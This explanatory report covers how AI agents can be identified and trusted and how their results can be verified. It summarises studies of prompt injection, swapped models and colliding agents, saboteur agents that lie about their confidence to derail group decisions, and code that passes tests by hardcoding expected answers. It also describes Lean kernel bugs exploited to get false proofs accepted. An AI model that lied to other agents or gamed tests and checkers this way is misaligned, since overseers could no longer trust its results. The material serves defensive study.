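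Checking that each helper's limit is within the purchasing agent's own limit doesn't cap their total spending. An agent with a $5,000 limit could give two helpers $4,000 each. Both tokens would pass, yet the helpers could spend $8,000 between them. To prevent this, one party has to keep a running balance for the owner's original permission, and every payment has to go through that party.

Revocation is also harder in a chain of delegation. If the owner cancels the purchasing agent's token, the freight agent's token is still unexpired and validly signed, so the carrier has to check the status of both. The more hand-overs there are, the more status lists the carrier needs, possibly from companies it has never dealt with.

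### A purchase with four signatures

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent apply delegation to payments. AP2's original version, published in September 2025, separates the user's advance instructions (the intent mandate), the finished order (the cart mandate) and the record for the payment network (the payment mandate). Verifiable Intent builds a chain of signed credentials from the card issuer to the user to the agent.

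Under a simplified mandate, the owner lets the purchasing agent buy parts for at most $5,000 until Friday at 18:00. The agent finds 200 wheel hubs at $23 each from an American supplier.

| Signer | Signed statement |
|---|---|
| The workshop's bank | This public key belongs to the holder of this card |
| The owner | The agent with this public key may buy parts for at most $5,000 until Friday, 18:00 |
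| The supplier | Order 7731: 200 hubs, $4,600, payable to this account |
| The purchasing agent | Pay $4,600 for order 7731 under this mandate (with the hashes of both) |

Whoever approves the payment verifies the signatures from the top down. The bank's signature confirms the owner's key, and the owner's signature confirms the agent's key. The verifier then checks that the order matches the payment, that the deadline hasn't passed and that 4,600 is within the 5,000 limit.

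Now suppose the agent tries to pay $7,900.

- If it changes the limit in the mandate from $5,000 to $7,900, the owner's signature no longer matches the text. The agent can't make a new one without the owner's private key.
- If it changes the amount in the supplier's order, the supplier's signature fails.
- If the supplier really did sign an order for $7,900 and the agent signs the payment, all four signatures are valid. The payment fails because 7,900 > 5,000.
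- If it splits the purchase into two orders of $3,950, each one passes. Only a running total for the mandate would stop the second.

The word "parts" in a mandate is harder to check than the amount. A program can compare 7,900 with 5,000, but it can't tell from a signature whether an invoice for "workshop supplies" is for parts. Listing product codes or approved sellers gives the owner a more reliable limit, though a planted instruction could still steer the agent to a poor choice within the mandate.

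Verifiable Intent also uses selective disclosure, which lets someone reveal only some fields of a signed record while others can still check the signature. The supplier can see the order and the payment network can see the payment, without either seeing everything.

A seller may still face several incompatible schemes. According to Vaughn in Forkast, Ant International, Visa and Mastercard announced a framework on 10 September 2026 to make their separate agent payment protocols work together. The framework had no specifications, governance or timeline.

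### What is a standard and what is in use

The oldest parts are the most settled:

- **Standards in wide use:** web certificates and OAuth 2.0. SPIFFE is an open specification, also in production, though it isn't an IETF standard.
- **Standards with little use by agents so far:** decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials, both from the World Wide Web Consortium.
- **Drafts:** WIMSE's token formats, Sweeney's proposal and ANS. The April 2026 version of the ANS draft, an independent submission, expired on 15 October 2026.
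- **Industry specifications:** KYA-OS, AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Vouched announced version 1.0.0 of KYA-OS about four months after the donation, and the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF Newsletter #64* mentions work towards version 1.2.

Some companies offer services before the specifications are final. GoDaddy has opened an ANS interface where developers can test registration, and Vouched sells a product based on KYA-OS. Neither fact shows how many agents use these identities in real transactions.

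### Binding tools to a certificate

Certificates and mandates mostly don't cover what an agent can do in practice. An agent can use the Model Context Protocol to find and add tools while it runs. In one of Zhou's examples, an agent with a certificate for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its certificate stays valid because its key hasn't changed. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation.

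His remedy is to include a hash of the agent's tools in its certificate. For each tool $i$, the list has an identifier $s_i$, a version $v_i$, a hash $h_i$ of the code and the permissions $P_i$. The issuer puts the list in a standard form and computes

$$H = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\{(s_i, v_i, h_i, P_i)\})\big).$$

Whenever the agent requests access, a checkpoint outside the model recomputes the hash $H$ from the agent's current tools and refuses if it differs from the hash in the certificate. Adding a browser, or replacing a tool's code under the same name, changes $H$, so a person or organisation has to approve a new certificate. The hash excludes conversations and memories because otherwise every message would invalidate the certificate.

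A closed-source tool has no public code to hash, so Zhou hashes its public description, including its name, version and interface. The company that runs a price-comparison tool could then start favouring one bearing supplier without changing $H$.

Verifying the certificate chain took 97 microseconds on a laptop. With the other checks and a signed log entry, the total was about 0.62 milliseconds per tool call. In a test with five agents that used a commercial model, these steps added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly a minute.

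Zhou's system detected all seven attacks in that test, including a new tool, a swapped model and a chain of delegation that was too long. OAuth alone detected none. Zhou's system raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3%. But Zhou, who works for the company Genupixel, designed the attacks to cover the properties his system checks. The test shows that the mechanism works as intended, but gives little evidence of how well it would detect attackers who adapt to it.

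A full list of tools can also reveal how a company's agent works. Zhou's alternative version uses a signature scheme called BBS+, which lets an agent prove selected facts about its certificate without showing the rest. Checking such a proof took 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as the basic check.

### Five checks on every request

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine identity with several other checks. They call these checks planes:

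- **Identity:** the agent signs the request with its own key.
- **Trust:** the agent's certificate is in date, unrevoked and from an organisation that the receiver accepts.
- **Attestation:** the model, tools and standing instructions match an approved configuration.
- **Policy:** fixed rules apply to each tool call, such as a ban on changing another organisation's records.
- **Accountability:** a signed log records each permitted action.

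Every organisation runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys directly with its partners, so there is no shared root of trust. Each authority can vouch only for its own agents. If someone steals a workshop's issuing key, they can create false workshop agents but can't pose as the workshop's bearing supplier.

Nguyen and Husain tested 14 attacks on agents built on five models, with five wordings and three repetitions of each. The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed for some of these attacks.

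| Attack | No checks | With the first four planes |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20 | 100 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 100 |
| Repeated transaction | 15 | 75 |
| Unauthorised order to another organisation's agent | 15 | 71 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 52 |
| Collusion between agents | 31 | 32 |
| All 14 attacks | 43 | 84 |

Even without any checks, some attacks failed because the model refused, though how often this happened varied widely. Two models never resisted the prompt injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time. The checks removed this variation where a fixed rule covered the whole attack. They helped less with repeated transactions because the rule relied on a transaction number, which some models left out of their database entries. The fifth plane, the log, does not block attacks, but it flagged the collusion for later review.

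The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, including 151 for identity and trust. Agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 91% without them.

The overall improvement is less certain than it appears from the figures, because Nguyen and Husain inferred some values for three of the attacks from how the checks work. On the other 11 attacks, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Four of the five models that judged the results also served as agents in the test.

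All eight simulated organisations ran in one program on one computer, where the receiving side compared the model's name with the approved one. In the software package that Nguyen and Husain released, the agent's host reports which model, tools and instructions the agent is using. A dishonest host can report the approved ones while running others, so if the workshop didn't trust the research agent's operator, it would need secure hardware to sign the report.

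The simulation also kept each certificate's expiry date outside the signed text, so anyone able to edit a certificate could postpone its expiry. The flaw doesn't affect the reported results and is easy to fix, but it shows why "until Friday" has to be in the part of the mandate that the owner signs.

### Copies, updates and new instructions

The main objection to these schemes is that an agent has no fixed nature for an identity to describe. An ordinary program behaves much the same until someone changes its code, but an agent can behave differently after a change of model or instructions, or after reading a misleading page. Many copies of an agent can also share its name.

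Copying an agent matters most when each copy can spend money. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of a running agent without tying it to hardware. Hardware only partly solves the problem, because a chip that stops anyone from extracting the private key could still sign requests for any number of copies connected to it. If ten copies of the purchasing agent use the same $5,000 mandate, a running balance at the bank limits the damage better than trying to find the original.

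ANS requires a new version number and certificate whenever an agent's code or configuration changes, so a buyer can insist on the version that passed an audit. But this depends on the operator to register each change, and an operator who swaps the model without registering the change keeps a valid certificate. Reputation can also be misleading, because scoring services under ANS can attach an agent's record to its domain, so a new version inherits the old one's reputation.

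*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting undeclared changes to an agent through its behaviour. It combines a hash of the model, measurements of the agent's performance over time, a decentralised identifier and a delegation from a responsible person. If the performance no longer fits the declared model, the identity fails the check, even if a dishonest issuer approved the change. Like the statistical tests on replies, this needs a threshold that honest agents pass and similar, cheaper models fail.

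New instructions are the hardest change to cover. Nguyen and Husain's hash detects edits to the agent's standing instructions, and it stopped every such attack in their test. Like an enclave's measurement, it can't cover the web pages the agent reads while it works.

The objection is strong if a certificate is meant to predict what the agent will do, but much weaker if it is meant to establish who pays for mistakes. The workshop can hold the operator to a signed report regardless of which copy wrote it or what that copy had read. This works only if the workshop can trace the identity to someone it can reach. A did:key identifier on its own may not be traceable to anyone, and its owner can abandon it after one bad report and create another. A careful buyer would therefore also require a signature from a registered company or an identified person, although people disagree about how much that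 signature should reveal.

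## Agreement among agents when some are faulty

A research agent whose identity is known can still send a bad report. Suppose the workshop buys reports from five research agents, each run by a different operator, and orders from the supplier that most of them recommend. The workshop can still choose the right supplier even if one agent has a bug and another has taken a supplier's bribe. It doesn't have to know which agents failed, and it needs no proof or attestation from a model provider. This works as well with closed models as with open ones.

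Engineers have long used majority voting in machines that must not fail. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) wrote in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that the only way they knew to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. But a faulty part can give different values to different processors, so the healthy processors work from different data and their votes may split.

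### Why three members can't survive one liar

In the story that gives the problem its name, a commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The commander stands for any member that supplies information, such as an agent that reports a supplier's price.

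With three generals and unsigned messages, a single traitor can make this impossible. Lieutenant 1 might face either of these situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and claims that his order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this.

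Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. He must attack when the commander is loyal, so he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if the commander told him to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do different things when the commander is the traitor.

The general rule is that $n$ members can survive $f$ traitors only if

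$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

Suppose six members had a method for reaching agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two members. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six, so the three could reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

Four members can reach agreement when one is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values he holds. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant holds at least two correct values. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are honest and hold the same three values, so they make the same choice. This takes 9 messages, and the version for seven members and two traitors takes 156.

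Signatures make the problem easier because a lieutenant can no longer misquote the commander. If Lieutenant 2 shows Lieutenant 1 a signed order to retreat, and Lieutenant 1 holds a signed order to attack, both know that the commander is the traitor and can fall back on an agreed default. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, loyal members can settle on the same order however many traitors there are. To do this, members must be able to detect missing messages, in practice by setting a deadline. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the $3f+1$ rule applies even with signatures.

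All these protocols need a fixed list of members. If anyone could join, an attacker could create a thousand identifiers and cast a thousand votes, so the group still needs some of the identity checks it was trying to avoid.

### The same decision or the right one

A protocol of this kind guarantees that honest members use the same information, but not that the information is true. If the agent that reads a supplier's website reports €4.50 instead of €5.40, all the honest members will agree on €4.50. Lamport and colleagues recommend several independent sources for important inputs, such as several radars in a missile defence system. In the workshop, several agents would each consult a different price list.

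To combine their opinions, the members take turns as commander, and each sends its own answer to the rest. All honest members then hold the same list of answers and apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. Whether the majority is right depends on how good the members are and whether they make mistakes independently. Five independent agents that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority with probability

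$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 \approx 0.942.$$

The gain disappears quickly if the members are not all honest and independent. The table assumes a yes-or-no question.

| Five agents, each honest one right 80% of the time | Correct majority |
|---|---|
| All honest, with independent errors | 94.2% |
| One always votes for the wrong answer | 81.9% |
| Two always vote for the wrong answer | 51.2% |
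| All honest, but they share every error | 80.0% |

So a single lying agent removes almost all the advantage of voting over asking one agent. Voting also reduces accuracy when each agent is usually wrong. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

### When language models have to reach agreement themselves

The classical protocols are fixed programs, but agents built on language models could instead talk until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents proposed a number with a short justification, read each other's proposals and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if two-thirds voted to stop within 50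 rounds and all honest agents held the same number, which had to be one of the starting numbers.

Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of 4 agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Telling the larger model that there might be malicious agents lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

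Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest agents. Even one saboteur made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on a bad number. These saboteurs were weaker than a true Byzantine agent because they had to send everyone the same message.

For comparison, a few lines of ordinary code solve the problem in one round when there are no saboteurs, for example by having every agent take the lowest proposal. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) put ordinary code around the models. Their groups had 15 honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an even smaller model, and saboteurs that pushed towards opposite ends of the range. In theory, 15 honest agents can tolerate seven saboteurs, since that makes 22 agents in total, or 3 × 7 + 1. With only two saboteurs, the success rate in batches of ten runs ranged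 from 0% to 80%, depending partly on the settings.

The remedy was a filter from the classical literature. Before each agent sees the proposals, a program deletes the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest, where $f$ is the maximum number of saboteurs expected. With $f = 1$, the proposals 0, 21, 23, 24 and 50 become 21, 23 and 24. Nearly all filtered runs ended in agreement. When Anand and Pappas set the filter for six saboteurs but included none, two or four, all 30 runs succeeded.

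The filter even worked with more saboteurs than the classical bound allows. Anand and Pappas explain that their saboteurs proposed extreme values, which the filter removes by design, and had no information about it. A cleverer saboteur could propose values within the honest agents' range. The filter also needs answers that a program can sort, and supplier recommendations, for example, have no obvious highest and lowest. Still, where a fixed rule can combine the answers, it seems better to have models supply them and ordinary code produce the agreement. Larger models may agree more reliably, but both experiments tested only small ones.

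### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven agents found the right answer with six faulty (85.7%), while the classical bound allows only two. Their method, CP-WBFT, gives more weight to more confident agents. A small classifier uses the activations inside each agent's model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Each agent adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. When every agent could communicate with every other, the number of agents with the right answer rose from one to all seven.

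This is consistent with the bound, which covers members that may do anything. The six "Byzantine" agents ran Llama 3 8B, and the honest one ran the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The faulty agents could be wrong, and the experiment varied their positions in the network, but they didn't fake their confidence or tell different neighbours different things. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose so that strong models would do well and weak ones badly. The result is evidence that confidence can separate a good model's answers from a weaker model's honest mistakes.

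A stranger would also be unlikely to give a classifier access to their agent's activations. A second version of CP-WBFT instead asks the agents how confident they are, but with this version the group chose correctly on only 30% of safety questions, even when all the agents could talk to each other.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. Each group had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave a weak model's answer and claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and GPT-4o as the weak one, CP-WBFT reduced the agents' average accuracy from 69.0% to 14.3%.

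### How a bad answer spreads

In Zheng and colleagues' test, the network's shape determined how far an answer could spread, because each agent could adopt an answer only from its direct neighbours. In a star-shaped network with a faulty agent at the centre, the one good agent could reach only the centre, so two of seven agents ended up with the right answer, compared with three in a chain.

False answers spread through the same links as correct ones. CP-WBFT fell to 14.3% in the fully connected network that Lee and colleagues tested, but only to 37.1% in a sparser one. Extra links help if the group tends to trust its best member, but hurt if it tends to trust a liar. In the earlier example of a price per box mistaken for a price per bearing, the agents formed a chain, so each had only one source and received nothing that could contradict the error.

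Lee and colleagues propose that each agent judge the others' answers itself and ignore their claims about their own confidence. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats.

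This works only if enough agents communicate directly with each other. The theory assumes that every reliable agent has at most $F$ faulty neighbours and that the network is $(F+1)$-robust. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group. Suppose two teams of four agents share a single link, and $F = 1$. Each linked agent has only one neighbour in the other team, so the network isn't 2-robust. Both linked agents might discard the other team's answer, and the teams could then settle on different suppliers. In an $(F+1)$-robust network, every agent has at least one answer left after discarding, and information from at least one agent can still reach all the others.

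These guarantees are weaker than the classical ones. They don't ensure that the agents reach the same answer or that the answer is correct, because each agent uses its own model to score the others. An overconfident agent may discard correct answers.

Self-Anchored Consensus limited the harm done by adversarial agents. On the commonsense questions, average accuracy stayed at 69.5% in the fully connected network. In a harder test on competition mathematics, with four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversaries, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 93%, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT. But all four strong agents had started with the right answer to every question, so a simple vote before any discussion would have been right every time. Discussion did help smaller models, with strong agents running Qwen3-4B improving from 68% to 72% on 500 mathematics problems.

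Seven agents that discuss a question for six rounds make 91 model calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine agents, single-turn questions and one kind of attack. For an order of bearings, having the agents report separately and then vote seems the better starting point.

### Members that fail together

The number $f$ has to cover every member that a single cause could make faulty. A group of seven agents can tolerate two faults. If three of them depend on the same provider, an outage, a bug or a swapped model there causes three faults, one more than the limit. To survive the loss of any one provider, the group has to use at least four providers, with no more than two agents on each.

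An intermediary can create the same dependence without anyone noticing. Tieman and Markou (2026) reached 29 of the 38 models they studied in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* through one service, OpenRouter. This was harmless in an experiment, but a purchasing group built the same way could lose most of its members at once. Agents can also share a source. If all five research agents read the same supplier's page, an instruction planted there reaches all of them.

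Using different providers protects against outages and tampering, but it doesn't make the models' mistakes independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so their two votes would have counted as little more than one.

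### How much shared errors cost a vote

A simple model turns such correlations into voting results. Suppose that with probability $c$ all five agents make the same judgement, right or wrong, and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two agents' errors is then $c$, and the majority is right with probability

$$0.8c + 0.942(1-c).$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes when judging which of two replies is better. For leading models from different providers, the average correlation between errors was 0.42, about the same as between two of Google's Gemini models. With that correlation, the formula gives 88.2% instead of 94.2%. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. But the leading models were more accurate on this test, so a more independent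 group didn't always produce the best majority.

Forecasting looks worse. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. For a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 83.3%, so four extra agents would add about three percentage points.

Even these figures may be too optimistic, because all the models can fail on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), far more often than a standard statistical model predicts from the correlations between pairs. If each model erred independently on a fifth of questions, all 15 would be wrong about once in 30 billion questions. Weighting votes by confidence may not help on these questions. In a small exploratory sample, *When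 LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Shared errors also matter when agents decide separately. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would have got no interview. When each of the 20 used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used a single ranking, the figure would be 75%. Purchasing agents could similarly all reject an honest supplier for the same mistaken reason.

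One response is to choose models that write differently from one another. Tieman and Markou measured this difference by compressing two models' outputs together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space as a pair. After adjusting for which characters each model uses, they found that excess shared failure was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. The underlying association was modest, and they haven't tested whether groups chosen this way vote better.

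Voting can also be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Voting can't identify which one, but if someone can check the answers directly, one correct model is enough.

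## Checking the result instead of the agent

If the workshop can check an answer itself, it doesn't matter who produced it. Suppose 22 agents work independently, and each has a one in ten chance of finding the right answer. A majority of them would almost never be right, but the chance that at least one is right is $1 - 0.9^{22} \approx 0.90$, and a reliable check will pick out that answer. An agent that runs a swapped model or works for a rival can waste the workshop's time, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

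This approach works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The number 2,021,027 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn takes 169 divisions, but checking the answer, 1,009 × 2,003, takes one multiplication. No known method lets ordinary computers factor the 617-digit numbers in common encryption keys in a reasonable time, but a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly.

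A route can also be easier to check than to find. Suppose a van has to visit 15 customers and return to the workshop within 200 km. There are about 654 billion possible round trips, although good algorithms can skip most of them. To check a proposed route, the workshop adds up 16 distances.

The advantage can disappear when an agent claims that something doesn't exist. For example, no known kind of short proof can confirm in every case that there is no route under 200 km. Likewise, a signed quote shows that a supplier offers bearings at €4.50, but no single document shows that nobody sells them for less.

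### Programs that carry a proof

In 1997, the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to programs from untrusted sources, in a method he called proof-carrying code. Suppose the research agent sends the workshop a small program that looks up prices in a list of 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99. The workshop wants to be sure the program reads nothing else in the workshop's computer memory.

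1. The workshop publishes a rule that every read must use a position from 0 to 99.
2. The research agent writes a program that reads position $i$ only if $i < 100$. It sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule.
3. The workshop's own software works through the program and derives the formula that the proof has to establish. Here it says that for every whole number $i \ge 0$, if $i < 100$ then $i \le 99$.
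4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. The program can then run without further checks.

If the research agent had written $i \le 100$ by mistake, the formula would be false at $i = 100$, so no valid proof could exist. If someone alters the program on the way, the workshop derives the formula from the altered version, so either the proof fails or the altered program also obeys the rule. The method therefore needs no signature. But the proof covers only the published rule, so the program could still return the price of the wrong bearing.

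### A small checker for any proof

Proof assistants such as Lean do the same for mathematics. Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid, is small compared with the rest of the system. The software or language model that writes a proof can make any number of mistakes, as long as the kernel catches them.

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if $n$ is even, then $n^2$ is even" is a function. Its input is evidence that $n$ is even, in the form of a number $k$ with $n = 2k$. Its output is evidence that $n^2$ is even, in the form of the number $2k^2$, since $(2k)^2 = 2(2k^2)$. Lean's kernel checks that the function returns the type of evidence the statement requires.

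A proof can still have gaps. The word "sorry" in a Lean file stands for a missing proof, and an axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on and show whether it relies on "sorry". Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is a warning sign.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any $n > 2$. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project, funded for five years, to rewrite a proof for Lean.

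In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a group of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab behind the platform the team used next, says the agents also duplicated each other's work because they had no shared record of which statements depended on which. About 7% of the final proof, not counting boilerplate, came from these first attempts.

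The team then moved to that platform, Prove2Me, which keeps each theorem's statement separate from its proofs. To prove a theorem T, an agent can submit a proof that assumes two other theorems, A and B, that nobody has proved yet. Lean checks that T follows from A and B, which then become open tasks. An agent that takes on A needs only its statement, so it doesn't have to read the proof of T or know who wrote it. It can also split A into smaller tasks in the same way.

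Near the top of the tree is the step from a counterexample to Fermat's theorem to an unusual curve. One branch links this curve to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry. Another shows that the curve would then lead to a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist. Agents could work on both branches at once because each branch needed only the statements from the other. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything above it as proved.

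### Why a wrong proof can't enter the tree

Prove2Me accepts a proof only if it compiles, proves exactly the posted statement, and contains no "sorry" and no new axioms. Nobody can edit a statement once it is posted, so an agent can't make its own task easier or break proofs that rely on that statement.

An agent can post a false statement, because the list accepts statements without proof. But as long as Lean works correctly, nobody can prove it, so every theorem that depends on it stays unproved. Another agent can also disprove it. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier project in which one agent disproved another's lemma. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

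The Fermat agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone started on a proof. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after relying on an argument for a case that it should have calculated. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof. False statements therefore slowed the project but didn't threaten the result.

Checking each proof separately leaves one possible error, circular reasoning. If A assumes B and B assumes A, both proofs pass, although neither theorem has been established. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built the whole tree as a single Lean project, in which such a loop can't occur. The build fails if the final theorem depends on anything except Lean's three standard axioms. The team also ran comparator, a program that confirmed the theorem was the intended one, and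 nanoda, an independent implementation of Lean's kernel.

Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the proof and ran comparator himself. Compiling took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and a complete build takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. This is much less computing than 11 days of work by dozens of agents, and nobody had to read 13 million lines.

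### When the checker is wrong

A customer who relies on Lean trusts its kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the first, according to Lean's release notes (2026). The second let a malicious program get any statement accepted as proved, even when the customer used comparator. Ramana Kumar used it to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that nanoda accepted the false proof too. According to Lean, nanoda had a separate bug, and a single proof could exploit both.

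An independent checker protects well against accidents, because two programs rarely have the same bug. It protects less well against an agent that earns money for accepted proofs, since that agent can look for bugs in both programs. The Fermat project later moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, which includes both kernel fixes.

Customers also have to read the list of axioms a proof relies on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean accepted as a proof of the theorem. Lean's definition of a text function and the compiled code for it gave different results for the same input. This produced a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms included an extra one that showed the proof relied on the compiler.

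### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A theorem about every number $x$ that is both greater than 1 and less than 1 is true whatever its conclusion, because no such number exists. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their source.

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found a subtler example in a project about sets of whole numbers. In the original theorem, a single constant works for all the sets, but the Lean version lets each set have its own constant, which is a much weaker claim.

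*Fyan* (2026) describes software that matches each condition in the source with one in the Lean version. If the source assumes $x > 0$ and $x < 1$ but the Lean version assumes only $x > 0$, the software records an omission. Omitting an assumption from a theorem is fairly harmless, since a proof for all positive $x$ also covers those below 1. Adding one is more dangerous because the theorem then covers fewer cases than the reader expects.

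Venturim and colleagues had language models compare 98 definitions and theorems from three papers with the corresponding Lean code. Of the items that Gemini 3.8 Flash reported as fully formalised, nearly 18% were not. GPT-6 Sol made no such errors but recognised only about half of the fully formalised items. These rates are uncertain because only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised.

*M2F* (2026) relies on human experts for the final comparison, partly because models that review each other's work can miss the same errors. Prove2Me reduces the human work by having people approve only the main goal, its definitions and the key intermediate results. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source.

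The statement of Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check. It involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so a reader can check it in a minute. Many of the intermediate theorems cover only the special case that the proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

### Tests that faulty code passes

Most software comes with tests instead of proofs. Suppose an agent writes a function that calculates how many boxes of ten the workshop needs for $n$ bearings. The tests check that 400 bearings need 40 boxes, 100 need 10 and 30 need 3. A function that divides by ten and rounds down passes all three tests but returns 40 for 405 bearings, one box too few. An agent that can read the tests could also write a function that contains just the three expected answers.

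Secret random tests would expose both functions quickly, because rounding down gives the wrong answer for nine out of ten order sizes. Like any random sample, they would probably miss a fault that affects only one input in a million. A proof can cover every input if the workshop states precisely what it wants. For $n > 0$, the number of boxes $b$ should satisfy

$$10b \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad 10(b-1) < n.$$

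Even a function with such a proof gives the wrong result if the boxes hold twelve bearings.

### How much of the bearing order has a checker

The table breaks the workshop's purchase into eight claims that it relies on.

| Claim | How the workshop can check it |
|---|---|
| 400 bearings at €4.50 cost €1,800, within the €2,000 limit | Calculate it |
| The bearings fit the axle | Compare the supplier's data sheet with the drawing |
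| The supplier exists | Look it up in the company register |
| The supplier offers this price | Get a signed quote |
| The parcel will arrive on time | Wait |
| The bearings will last | Test some after delivery |
| Nobody sells them for less | Search for a cheaper offer, without ever being certain |
| This supplier is the best choice | No general check |

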